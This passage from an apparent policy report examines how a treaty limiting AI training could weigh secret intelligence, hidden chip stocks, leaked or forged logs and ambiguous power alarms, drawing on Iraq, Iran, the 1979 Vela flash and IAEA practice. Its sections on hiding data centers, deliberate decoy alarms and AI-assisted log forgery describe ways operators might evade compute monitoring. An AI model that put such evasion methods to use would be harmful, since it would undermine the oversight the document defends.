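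*The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, an IAEA report from March 2003, described how centrifuge experts had examined whether the tubes were for centrifuges. Iraq gave them design documents, purchase records, samples and the minutes of the committees that ran the rocket project. These explained the tubes' specifications. Iraqi engineers had copied the dimensions of a few imported rockets before 1987, the copies worked badly, and successive committees changed the requirements. The agency concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges. Iraq's explanation was persuasive because it accounted for details that the inspectors could check against old records and interviews.

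The claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger rested largely on documents describing a sale. The International Atomic Energy Agency compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government and found that they were forgeries. CNN (2003) reported that one letter, dated October 2000, carried the signature of a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years.

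American analysts already had doubts. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), written four days after the IAEA's announcement, accepted that the documents were not authentic and noted that the United States had expressed concern about their accuracy when it gave them to the inspectors that February. President Bush had nevertheless used the uranium claim in a speech in January. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) recounts that the US Department of Energy, despite the thin evidence about Niger, concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and quotes a senior intelligence officer who said that this position "made sense politically". Doubts within an intelligence service can disappear as a claim moves up to the officials who use it, so a treaty body should ask for the doubts along with the claim.

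The inspectors also visited buildings that satellite images had shown Iraq constructing or repairing since 1998. After 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites, they had found no sign of a revived weapons program. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later. According to the Arms Control Association, a commission appointed by Bush concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. The inspections had worked as a test of the intelligence, but the governments that supplied it were free to ignore the result.

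### The documents on Iran's past work

The IAEA faced a harder problem in Iran, where much of the evidence consisted of documents from other governments about work that had mostly stopped. In 2005 the agency received videos and more than a thousand pages of correspondence, reports and drawings that seemed to come from a secret nuclear weapons project. Iran called the material forged. It also had difficulty responding in detail, because the agency had much of the material only in electronic form and was not allowed to give Iran copies.

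Over the next six years, inspectors checked the documents against information from more than ten countries, purchase records, satellite images and interviews, including with a foreign scientist who had worked in Iran. Iran confirmed some details, such as research on fast-acting detonators, but said this work had civilian and conventional military uses. In November 2011 the agency judged the information "overall, credible", explaining that independent sources agreed on the technical content, the people and organizations involved, and the dates.

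The word "overall" mattered because the agency had not authenticated every page. A forger can make a thousand pages agree with each other, but would find it much harder to match them to purchase records in other countries and to facts that Iran later admitted. The judgment did not mean that Iran had built a weapon. In its final assessment in December 2015, the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies.

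### Rules for using secret evidence

A treaty could require independent corroboration of intelligence, give the accused a chance to answer, have cleared experts examine the evidence, and separate using intelligence to direct an inspection from using it as proof.

Corroboration counts only if the sources are independent. The body should ask where each government got its information, since five governments may be repeating one informant. It should also ask what the accuser examined but left out of its case. Suppose an intelligence agency monitors 100 law-abiding data centers with a test that has a 1 percent false alarm rate. The chance that at least one will look suspicious is 63 percent. If the accuser shows the body only that result, the evidence will seem far stronger than it is.

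The accused needs enough detail to answer. An operator told that 2,000 chips in a particular building ran undeclared work from March 3 to March 6 can produce its job records, but if told only that it trained a forbidden model, it can only deny it. An accuser can often disclose the place and dates without revealing its source, especially if many people or sensors could have supplied them. Inspectors could hide the lead further by visiting the site along with several others chosen at random, though this would use up scarce inspections.

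Experts with security clearance can examine secret evidence that the accused may not see. In the North Korean case the whole Board saw the satellite images, but a body that includes the accused or its allies would need a smaller panel to review such evidence. Some British courts let a security-cleared lawyer challenge secret evidence on behalf of a person who may not see it. Once the lawyer has seen the evidence, they usually can't discuss it with that person, so they may miss an innocent explanation that only that person knows.

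Carnegie and Carson examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation and found that states shared more intelligence after the IAEA became better able to protect it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities then fell. Other changes after the Gulf War may explain part of that decline. They also warn that governments gain quiet influence over the agency by supplying secret information.

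The last safeguard follows from the different thresholds for different responses. If a tip is 20 times as likely when there is a violation as when there is not, it raises a 0.1 percent probability of a violation to about 2 percent. That is above the 1 percent threshold for a query and could justify a routine visit, but it is far too low for a penalty. If inspectors then find training records, the body can rely on those and does not have to publish the tip.

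This works less well for a training run that takes 28 hours. Inspectors may arrive after the operator has copied the model elsewhere and wiped the chips, leaving only the secret evidence. A duty to keep records would help, since a later visit could still reveal either the run or that records are missing. A government could also act alone on what it knows, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow.

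### What governments could know about hidden chips

Intelligence would matter most for chips outside the monitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Chips with a known owner can still be in an unknown location. Epoch had found the facilities for just 15 percent of all the chips, though it looked only for large data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many more owners, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

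A million chips with no named owner do not identify a violator. Some belong to small companies that nobody has asked, and others could be in warehouses or broken. These explanations apply in every country, so the gap is about as likely to exist whether or not a particular state is cheating. The count is also too rough to reveal a single hidden cluster of 10,000 chips. Such a cluster is about one in 2,000 of the world total, so a 1 percent error in that total would equal 20 of them. China has 1.1 million chips with no named owner and the rest of the world has 3.4 million, so accusing China on this basis would be no fairer than accusing everyone else.

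A count of one buyer's chips can be much stronger evidence. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers. If those records show that a company received 60,000 chips and inspectors can find only 48,000, the company should have to account for the other 12,000. The discrepancy doesn't prove that anyone trained a model, since the chips may have been stolen, resold or scrapped. But 12,000 H100s could complete a prohibited run in about a day, which justifies an urgent search.

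Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips and their memory, while operators can spread training over many buildings. Tracking chips from the factory would still not account for those already sold.

Smaller sites are harder to find from outside. The descriptions and counts below come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the run times use the same assumptions as before.

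| Size of site | Power | What it looks like from outside | Data centers worldwide of at least that size | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers on an unusually small building | 335 to 1,325 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 11.6 days |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | 116 days |

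The 10-megawatt limit for satellites rests on a single study. Its image classifier found every data center above that size and missed the four smaller ones in its sample. Four misses are too few to show that smaller sites are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think, however, that searchers could confidently rule out deliberately hidden sites, even ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

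*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an operator could train a model on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in a hidden underwater data center, but only under demanding conditions, because large training runs need frequent repairs. It considers a data center easier to hide in a mine, and easier still in an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff would attract little attention. Scher and colleagues note that large sites need transmission lines that are visible to satellites. Baker and colleagues propose asking suppliers of specialized data center equipment for their records and having inspectors check declared data centers for hidden rooms.

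Even a successful search proves only part of the case. A building that draws a steady 10 megawatts could be a cryptocurrency mine, and the United States alone has 137 known ones. Someone would usually have to go inside to check.

### Insiders and forged files

Someone who worked on a secret training run can reveal what satellites can't, such as what the chips were doing and who gave the order. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claims. The chance that anyone comes forward depends on how many people know. If each of 200 staff members has a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 87 percent, compared with 18 percent for 20 staff members. The chance could be much lower if all the staff fear the same security service.

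Insiders can also lie. Before the Iraq war, American intelligence agencies relied heavily on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He had invented the story, and the Americans had worked mainly from the reports of German officers who questioned him. A treaty body should therefore question a whistleblower directly, find out what the person saw firsthand, and ask for details that inspectors can check. If an engineer names a rack of chips and three dates, for example, inspectors can compare those details with the power readings, which they cannot do with hearsay that "everyone knew."

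Documents are easier to fake than they were in 2003. Mistakes in names and dates exposed the Niger letters as forgeries, but a forger can now use an AI model to look for such mistakes and write months of consistent computer logs. The strength of a leaked log as evidence therefore depends on how likely someone is to forge it. Suppose a damaging log would leak in 20 percent of violations, and a convincing forgery would appear in 1 percent of cases without a violation. The log's likelihood ratio is then about 20, even if a genuine log would be conclusive.

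Such a log, added to the power alarm at the data center, would raise the probability of a violation from 9 percent to about 66 percent. But that calculation treats the two as independent, and a forger can write a log to match an alarm that is already public. A log that reached inspectors before anyone announced the alarm would be much stronger evidence, so the body should keep alarms confidential at first and record when each document arrives.

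A better check is for inspectors to calculate the leaked log's fingerprint and compare it with the one the operator filed under a record-keeping system. If they match, the operator committed to that log and can't dismiss it as a fake. If they don't match, the log may be a forgery or a genuine second log that the operator kept secret. Inspectors would then have to compare both versions with evidence that neither the operator nor a forger could have altered, such as the inspectors' own power readings from the days the logs cover.

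## When the evidence conflicts and stays inconclusive

Inspectors may compare leaked logs, filed fingerprints and power readings and still not know whether a prohibited training run took place. The United States faced similar doubt after September 22, 1979, when one of its satellites recorded a double flash of light typical of a nuclear explosion, somewhere over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. The main suspects, Israel and South Africa, had both joined the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. American agencies and scientists drew opposite conclusions from the evidence, and the government never issued a finding.

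### The flash

A nuclear fireball in the air flashes twice. The shock wave around it briefly blocks the light from the hotter interior, then lets it out in a second pulse about 100 times as long as the first. The satellite, Vela 6911, carried two sensors designed to detect this pattern, and both recorded it. In October three scientists advising the CIA judged the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion. One of them, the physicist Richard Garwin, put the odds at two to one in favor (Burr and Cohen, 2016, *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*).

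The White House then appointed a panel of eight scientists under Jack Ruina, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In May 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, though it could not rule one out. *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion*, by the president's science adviser, Frank Press (1980), lists the panel's reasons. Nobody had found persuasive supporting evidence, Vela satellites had recorded non-nuclear flashes with some of the same features, and the two sensors' readings had differed in a way not seen in earlier tests.

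The two sensors recorded different brightness levels for the second pulse. This suggested a source close to the satellite, which the sensors would have viewed from different angles. The panel proposed that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight. It placed the flash in the "zoo", a collection of about a hundred unexplained signals from Vela satellites.

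*The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (Wright and De Geer, 2017) found that the panel's comparison with earlier tests was weaker than it looked. A memory fault had cut off the later part of the satellite's recordings from 1972 to 1978, so for seven years before the flash it had no full recording of a confirmed test from both sensors. The sensors' readings also normally drift apart late in the second pulse, and the panel's comparison left out that part of the earlier recordings. The drift might have started sooner on an aging satellite. Nobody had modeled the debris explanation in detail, and the satellite's shape would have sent most debris away from the sensors.

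The paper's statistical argument is less convincing. Of 83 zoo events, 39 were about as bright as the 1979 flash or dimmer, and 3 lasted longer than 100 milliseconds. If brightness and duration are unrelated, 1.7 percent of zoo events should have both features. The paper converts this to one in 5,000, but 1.7 percent is one in 59, so a collection of 83 could easily include such an event. The stronger evidence is that no known zoo event had produced a convincing nuclear double flash on both sensors.

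### Sounds, sheep and missing fallout

Aircraft collected no fallout, and the National Security Agency found no relevant messages. Cohen and Burr report in *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* that the Air Force took several days to send the aircraft, a delay that John Deutch, then a senior energy official, called "chillingly bad". A small explosion near the sea surface in stormy weather would also have dropped most of its fallout nearby. Finding no fallout is therefore only weak evidence against a test.

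Underwater microphones near Ascension Island supplied the strongest supporting evidence. The Naval Research Laboratory traced a sound to the area of South Africa's remote Prince Edward Islands and found that its timing matched the flash. In a companion paper to their study of the flash, De Geer and Wright (2018) report that the laboratory put the signal about 25 decibels above the background, while the Ruina panel described it as only a few decibels above. They also report that the panel counted 176 signals above the background in 156 hours, but the laboratory found no other signal of the same kind in the 30 days before or after.

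These counts lead to very different conclusions. If analysts accept any sound within five minutes of the expected time as a match, an unrelated sound would match about 17 percent of the time at the panel's rate, but only about 1 time in 8,600 if such sounds occur once in 60 days. De Geer and Wright suspect that the two groups analyzed different microphones or different paths of the sound, but they cannot check because the laboratory's 300-page report is still secret. The laboratory sent it to the White House five weeks after the panel had finished. Garwin (2019), in *More from a Ruina-panel Member*, writes that the data might persuade him there was an explosion, but that a verbal account of the data cannot.

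The radioactive evidence came from the thyroids of sheep slaughtered in Melbourne that October and November. Lester Van Middlesworth, a professor in Tennessee who regularly tested animal thyroids for fallout, at first thought the samples contained no iodine-131, a fission product with a half-life of eight days. When he measured them again months later, a faint signal from the first measurements had disappeared, as it would have if it came from iodine-131. Three experts initially rated that signal at six, five and one standard deviations above the background, then agreed on 3.1. Random noise would produce a signal that strong about once in a thousand measurements.

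That makes it likely that the iodine was real, but does not show where it came from. Medical and industrial uses can also release iodine-131. De Geer and Wright considered civilian sources and concluded that a nuclear explosion was the only realistic explanation. A cloud from the suspected site would have passed over southeastern Australia on September 26, when rain fell on pastures that supplied the slaughterhouse.

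The later studies make a nuclear test more likely than the Ruina panel thought. No single instrument fault could have produced the flash, the sound and the iodine. However, the analysts knew the date of the flash when they searched for other traces, which makes a coincidental match easier to find. A search also provides evidence only if some possible result would count against the theory. Garwin recalls a Defense Intelligence Agency official whose method would have counted any random data as support for an explosion.

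### Why there was no finding

The panel's charter, *Nuclear Explosion Panel*, called for numerical limits on the probability of a natural cause, but the panel said it could not calculate the likelihood of an explosion. One member, in a press quotation included in Garwin's notes, said the panel began at four to one in favor of an explosion and ended at four to one against. That change would be justified only if the evidence the panel heard in between was 16 times as likely without an explosion as with one.

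Cohen and Burr recount that in 1985 Ruina told Alden Mullins, a nuclear proliferation analyst, that the panel had thought both a meteoroid and a weapon unlikely. Ruina said his job had been to see whether there was any explanation other than a nuclear explosion. Another member, Richard Muller, denied that this remark represented the panel's view. If Ruina's account is right, the task was too narrow. An alternative can be possible and still be much less likely than the accusation, so the panel needed to compare how likely the two were.

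The CIA put the probability of a nuclear test at over 90 percent, but a White House committee agreed in January 1980 that "we don't know what happened, and must proceed in policy terms accordingly". The United States resumed nuclear talks with South Africa. In February President Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test. A finding against Israel could have led to sanctions and endangered the peace treaty Carter had just negotiated between Israel and Egypt. John Despres, a former CIA official, recalled that the standard of proof for acting was well above what the intelligence could support, and that this was convenient. He thought the high standard left no need to pressure the panel.

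### Adding evidence without counting it twice

At the data center that lent chips to the physics group, the power alarm left a 9 percent probability of a violation. Suppose inspectors then find a gap in the logs, which is five times as likely if there was a violation as if there wasn't. Multiplying the odds by five raises the probability to about 33 percent. An informant's report that is ten times as likely under a violation then raises it to about 83 percent.

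This multiplication is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent. The correct rule is

combined likelihood ratio = ratio for the alarm × ratio for the gap, given the alarm.

Suppose most false alarms come from power faults that also interrupt the logs. A gap in the logs might then be just as likely after a false alarm as after a real one, so it would add no evidence that the alarm was real. The table compares this case with two others, assuming the informant knew nothing about the alarm or the gap.

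| Evidence so far | Alarm and gap are independent | Faults often cause both | Inspectors confirm that a fault caused both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Alarm and gap | 33% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Alarm, gap and informant | 83% | 50% | 1% |

If a single fault could have caused both the alarm and the gap, the gap adds no weight beyond the alarm's. Proof that the fault happened removes the alarm's weight too. Inspectors should therefore check for a fault before multiplying the weights of the evidence, preferably in the power company's records, since a violator could stage a fault at its own site. That check could matter more than finding a second informant.

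### Keeping a case open without an accusation

If the probability of a violation stays near 50 percent, the monitoring body can err by letting a false alarm escalate into a confrontation, or by leaving the matter unresolved for so long that it ends up tolerating cheating.

Confidential consultation mainly reduces the first danger. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss compliance with their first agreements limiting strategic arms. The next year, the United States noticed new silos at Soviet missile sites, which would have been a violation if they were for missiles. The Soviet delegation replied in private that the silos were protected launch-control posts. The United States gathered more intelligence, concluded that the explanation was true, and closed the question in early 1977.

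Four years was tolerable because the silos stayed where American satellites could observe them, but a training run can finish in 28 hours. The commission was also much less effective when one side kept giving a false explanation. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defenses did not allow one. Moscow insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space and admitted the violation only in 1989. A confidential channel therefore needs a deadline after which either side can take the case to a wider body.

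There was no such channel in the Vela case. Burr and Cohen report that South African officials asked why Washington had not approached them in confidence right after the flash. American diplomats sought a meeting with the prime minister only after the story had leaked, and they never got one. If consultation were routine after every alarm, asking a question would not imply an accusation.

The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, which is not in force, sets a faster pace by requiring a state to answer a request for clarification within 48 hours. But a quick answer does not always settle the matter. In August 1997 American officials suspected a Russian nuclear test, which Russia denied. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) reports that the tremor came from under the Kara Sea, 130 kilometers from the test site. The US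 government still took more than two months to rule out an explosion. The seismologist Lynn Sykes (1997) warned that the widely publicized accusation could hurt the treaty's chances in the Senate.

Confident conclusions about very small events can also be wrong. In 2015 researchers concluded that a magnitude 1.5 tremor in North Korea was a small nuclear explosion. *North Korean seismic event of May 2010 likely was earthquake* (2016) reports that a later comparison of two types of seismic wave pointed to an earthquake instead. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret test in June 2020, saying there was "very little possibility" that a magnitude 2.75 event at China's test site was anything but an explosion (Connecticut Public, 2026). The accusation came more than five years after the event, too late to serve as a warning, and a confidential request for data in 2020 might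 have prevented it if it is false.

Joint measurement gives the two sides data to discuss instead of only a denial. In November 1979, a New Zealand laboratory thought it had found fresh fallout in rainwater. It remeasured the original sample, tested a larger one, and withdrew the claim within about ten days. At a data center, both sides could run known inference and known training on the disputed chips, and deliberately cause a power fault, to see which reproduced the alarm. This lowers the risk of escalation, but a cheater could use the tests to stall, so the disputed job should stay paused during testing.

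A temporary pause stops that job without determining what it was. The operator saves its work, both sides seal a copy, and the chips stop for five days. The alarm alone can justify a step this mild. The power-off clause in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would instead keep chips off for as long as the monitors lacked assurance. A fixed limit protects a compliant operator better, but a violator could wait for it to expire. If doubt remained after five days, the chips could restart with slower network connections, which hinder training more than inference.

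Finally, the body can keep the file open and set a date to review it. Reviewers of the Vela case one year after the Ruina panel's report would have had the Navy's acoustic study and the agreed figure for the iodine. But the evidence stayed scattered among agencies, and in 2018 an *Editor's Note* in the journal Science & Global Security was still calling for declassification and a joint international review. Daley points out that the parties cannot use a technical protocol to settle whom they will trust to judge ambiguous evidence. Whoever judges the evidence needs access to all of it, and Garwin recalls that only some of the Ruina panel's members had extensive clearances for satellite intelligence.

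Leaving a case open can become a way to drop it without saying so. To prevent this, the treaty could keep extra monitoring in place until the review and require the reviewers to publish their reason for ending or extending the monitoring. Between reviews, only new evidence should reopen the argument, so that an accuser cannot raise the same anomaly every month.

### Repeated small anomalies

Ten weak anomalies can amount to strong evidence if they are independent. If each is 1.5 times as likely with a violation as without one, the ten multiply the odds of a violation by about 58, raising a 0.1 percent probability to about 5 percent. If one badly calibrated meter caused all ten, they provide little more evidence than a single anomaly would.

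The monitoring body also has to allow for chance. Suppose a compliant data center has an average of two unexplained anomalies a year, occurring at random. The chance of it having seven or more in a year is about 0.5 percent, so among 500 compliant data centers, two or three would be expected to reach seven each year. A count of seven is therefore a good reason to order a full audit, but not to find a violation.

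Inspectors can make the opposite mistake by closing each anomaly separately as too small to matter. If they leave an anomaly unexplained when they close a file, the undocumented chip-hours should still count toward the operator's training total.

### Who pays for an unwarranted pause

If the probability of a violation is 9 percent, about ten of every eleven pauses will stop permitted work. Pausing 10,000 H100s for five days loses 1.2 million chip-hours, worth $2.4 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. Pausing the whole cluster after every such alarm would therefore cost compliant operators about $24 million for each real violation interrupted. Pausing only 2,000 disputed chips would reduce the cost of each pause to $480,000.

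If operators had to pay for a pause, a rival could slow them down for free by raising doubts, but if the accuser always had to pay, poorer states might not report real suspicions. Compensating operators from a fund to which states contribute in proportion to their chips would avoid both problems. Operators should lose some or all of this compensation if they prolonged the pause by failing to keep required records.

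Under the test ban treaty, if the executive council finds an inspection request frivolous or abusive, it can charge the requesting state for the preparations and suspend its right to make further requests. A training treaty could apply the same rule to requests to pause training, as long as it did not treat good-faith mistakes as abuse. If it did, states would report only the violations they could already prove.

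### Deliberate false alarms

An operator could also set off alarms on purpose by running harmless programs that look like training. It might do this to learn what the sensors detect, use up the inspectors' time, or make them stop responding to alarms. Repeated warnings slowed Israel's response in 1973. It mobilized troops that spring for an Egyptian attack that did not come, and was slow to mobilize before Egypt attacked in October.

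Harmless decoys can work because they make each alarm weaker evidence of a violation. Suppose a site's sensor detects 99 percent of violations, and the probability of a violation before any alarm is 0.1 percent. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, an alarm raises that probability to about 9 percent. If decoys increase the false alarm rate to 10 percent, an alarm raises it to only about 1 percent. If the body reacts by making the sensor less sensitive, the operator can cheat with less risk of detection.

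The treaty could instead require operators to declare unusual jobs in advance and keep enough data for inspectors to rerun them. Inspectors would fully examine a random selection of the alarms, so a violator could not count on hiding a real run among decoys. A site that repeatedly exceeded an agreed alarm rate would have to pay for the extra inspections and give up compensation for pauses, even without proof that the alarms were deliberate. Compensation should be slightly less than the chips would have earned, or an operator with idle chips could profit from getting them paused.

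The accuser can also trigger alarms, by tampering with a sensor or interfering with the power supply to a rival's data center. Each side should therefore have its own sensor on the same cable and keep the raw readings. If only the accuser's sensor recorded the anomaly, the body should examine both sensors before it pauses any chips.

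## Graded findings instead of a yes or no

If a treaty body can find a violation only when it is 90 percent sure, and can make no other finding, it has to report an 11 percent suspicion and an 89 percent suspicion in the same way. It could instead publish the probability or choose a phrase such as "likely" from an agreed scale, and separately state how much it trusts its sources. If inspectors lacked the access to form any view, it could report that it was unable to determine what had happened.

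### Probability and confidence

Before American forces raided a compound in Pakistan in 2011, analysts disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was there. According to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the CIA's deputy director put the probability at 60 percent, while other analysts put it at 40. President Obama later called it a "55-45 situation".

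The 55 percent figure is a probability, while confidence concerns the evidence behind it. One practical measure of confidence is how far the estimate might move if analysts kept looking, and the sensible decision at 55 percent depends on this. If another week of surveillance could have raised the figure to 95 percent or lowered it to 10, Obama had a good reason to wait. If analysts had already learned all they could from outside the compound, waiting would only have given bin Laden more time to leave.

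Readers can easily confuse confidence with likelihood. Someone who skims "we have high confidence that a violation is unlikely" may remember only "high confidence" and "violation". ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which applies to US intelligence analysts, therefore forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons programs used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. Partly because of that estimate, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring reviews of how well intelligence agencies express uncertainty.

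### Wording in use

The American standard, known as ICD 203, gives analysts seven grades of likelihood.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
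| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The boundaries between grades have to match the thresholds for action. "Likely" covers probabilities from just over 50 percent to 80 percent. A treaty that allowed some response only above 70 percent could not use this scale, because a "likely" violation might fall on either side of the threshold.

A veteran analyst writing in The Cipher Brief complains instead that the scale requires finer distinctions than anyone can draw, and adds that few of the thousands of assessments they worked on used it. But the grades on either side of "roughly even chance" each span 25 percentage points. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them to verbal categories like these made them less accurate. Those forecasters regularly learned whether they had been right, which people judging suspected treaty violations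 seldom do.

US reports on arms control compliance use no such scale. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of a "likely violation" of the limit on nuclear tests, a phrase that combines a probability with a legal conclusion. In 2020 the State Department used a much weaker phrase about China, reporting that activity at its test site and a lack of transparency "raise concerns" about whether it was observing a complete halt to nuclear explosions. Neither phrase has a fixed percentage, so a reader cannot tell how much more evidence the first required.

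In January 2023, the State Department reported to Congress on New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia had refused inspections, and the department said it could not certify Russian compliance. It added that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of 2022, but that it had high confidence there had been no large-scale activity above the limits. A body enforcing a training limit could also grade its findings, for example by reporting that an operator probably trained a model but is unlikely to have used more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

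The IAEA's annual conclusions depend mainly on how much the agency could check. The IAEA gives these 2024 figures for states that have renounced nuclear weapons.

| Conclusion for 2024 | Number of states |
|---|---|
| "All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" | 75, all with the Additional Protocol |
| Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 61 with the Additional Protocol, 31 without |
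| No conclusion | 15 with an outdated protocol for states with little nuclear material, 3 without a safeguards agreement |

A state without the Additional Protocol may receive only the second conclusion even if it has given inspectors no cause for suspicion. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) explains that the agency needs the protocol's extra access to give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material. States with the protocol also receive the second conclusion while the agency is still evaluating them. States have a reason to seek the first conclusion, because it can lead to fewer inspections at their declared sites.

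The grade can be low for reasons unrelated to the state's conduct. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), regrets that Ukraine again did not receive the first conclusion for 2025 because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from some material. The agency had found nothing in Ukraine to suggest a proliferation concern. The agency also could not draw a conclusion about material at several Iranian sites, which the EU blamed on Iran's lack of cooperation. A bare "no conclusion" would not distinguish a state that obstructs inspectors from one that has been invaded, so the body should publish the reason too.

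The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) separates what the agency verified about Iran, what it estimated and what it no longer knows. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent in June 2025, of which it had verified 432.9. It could not provide any information about how much remained or where it was. Governments can act on each of these statements without agreeing on a verdict about Iran as a whole.

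In 2018, a fact-finding team from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) concluded that sarin was "very likely" used as a weapon at Ltamenah, Syria, on March 24, 2017. In 2020, a second OPCW team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force was responsible. The second team was answering the harder question of who carried out the attack, so the change in wording does not necessarily mean that the evidence had weakened. "Reasonable grounds" is also only a minimum, so the same phrase applies to a case that barely meets it and one that is nearly certain.

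That minimum was enough for a serious but reversible penalty. After the 2020 finding, the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, but Syria did not. In April 2021 the member states voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its right to vote.

### How readers take the words

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 percent chance of success. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount that the Chiefs told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favorable.

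Experiments suggest that this kind of misunderstanding is common. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 Americans what probabilities they thought the UN's climate panel meant by terms such as "very likely." The panel uses that term for probabilities above 90 percent, but readers' estimates were much closer to 50. Their answers also varied with their views on climate change. A later study in 24 countries found the same shift toward 50 percent, and adding the numerical range to each sentence reduced it. If readers of a treaty finding behave the same way, they will underestimate the chance of a "very likely" violation and overestimate the chance of a "very unlikely" one. Rival governments may also interpret the same term to suit what they already believe.

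Another remedy is to fit the scale to the way people already use the words. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) describes new scales built this way. In the most effective method, people rated how well each term fitted a series of percentages, and the boundary between two terms was set where the second began to fit better. Readers understood the resulting scales better than those of the climate panel, the US National Intelligence Council or British defense intelligence. A treaty would have to repeat the exercise in each official language, since the Chinese and English terms could otherwise cover different ranges.

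Some officials fear that numbers make a guess look scientific and encourage rash decisions. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and on American volunteers recruited online. The main group of 208 officials read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces. Half saw the probabilities as words and half saw them as percentages, such as 65 percent instead of "likely". They then rated their support for acting, and their support for waiting for more information, on a seven-point scale.

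Numerical probabilities did not increase average support for acting in any group. In the main group of officials, they lowered support by an average of 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. Among 1,458 online volunteers, the drop was 0.45 points. Another 199 officials read only about a hostage rescue with middling odds. When they saw numbers, their support for acting fell from 5.33 to 4.52 and their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The larger effect among these officials may therefore be specific to that scenario. Some readers may also have taken "likely" to mean more than 65 percent, in which case the number gave them lower odds than the word did.

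A second experiment found that using numbers can lead writers to overstate their certainty. Participants estimated the probability that statements about world affairs were true, and those who had to give percentages overstated their certainty more than those who chose from seven phrases. The weakest judges did so most. Training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments. The evidence therefore favors publishing numbers, provided the people who produce them have had some practice.

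### What grades make possible, and how they go wrong

The simplest argument for grades is that they let a body report its uncertainty honestly. A body that can publish "35 percent" doesn't have to pretend that it knows nothing or that it has a case. Grades also allow early action, because a body that can report a weak suspicion can query the operator or pause the job before a training run ends. Assessors can also revise a grade more easily than a verdict. It is ordinary practice to lower a probability from 60 to 30 percent after a rerun, but officials may try to avoid withdrawing a finding of guilt because doing so is embarrassing.

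Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, make a related case about software that detects AI-written text in academic publishing. They object that an accused author can't rebut a bare score of 0.87, because it isn't a definite claim. They want a detector to state the rule at issue, the probability of a violation, what evidence it used, what evidence was missing, and the conditions under which its error rate holds. It should also be able to report "insufficient evidence". A similar report for a power alarm might include the fact that nobody had tested the sensor on physics simulations.

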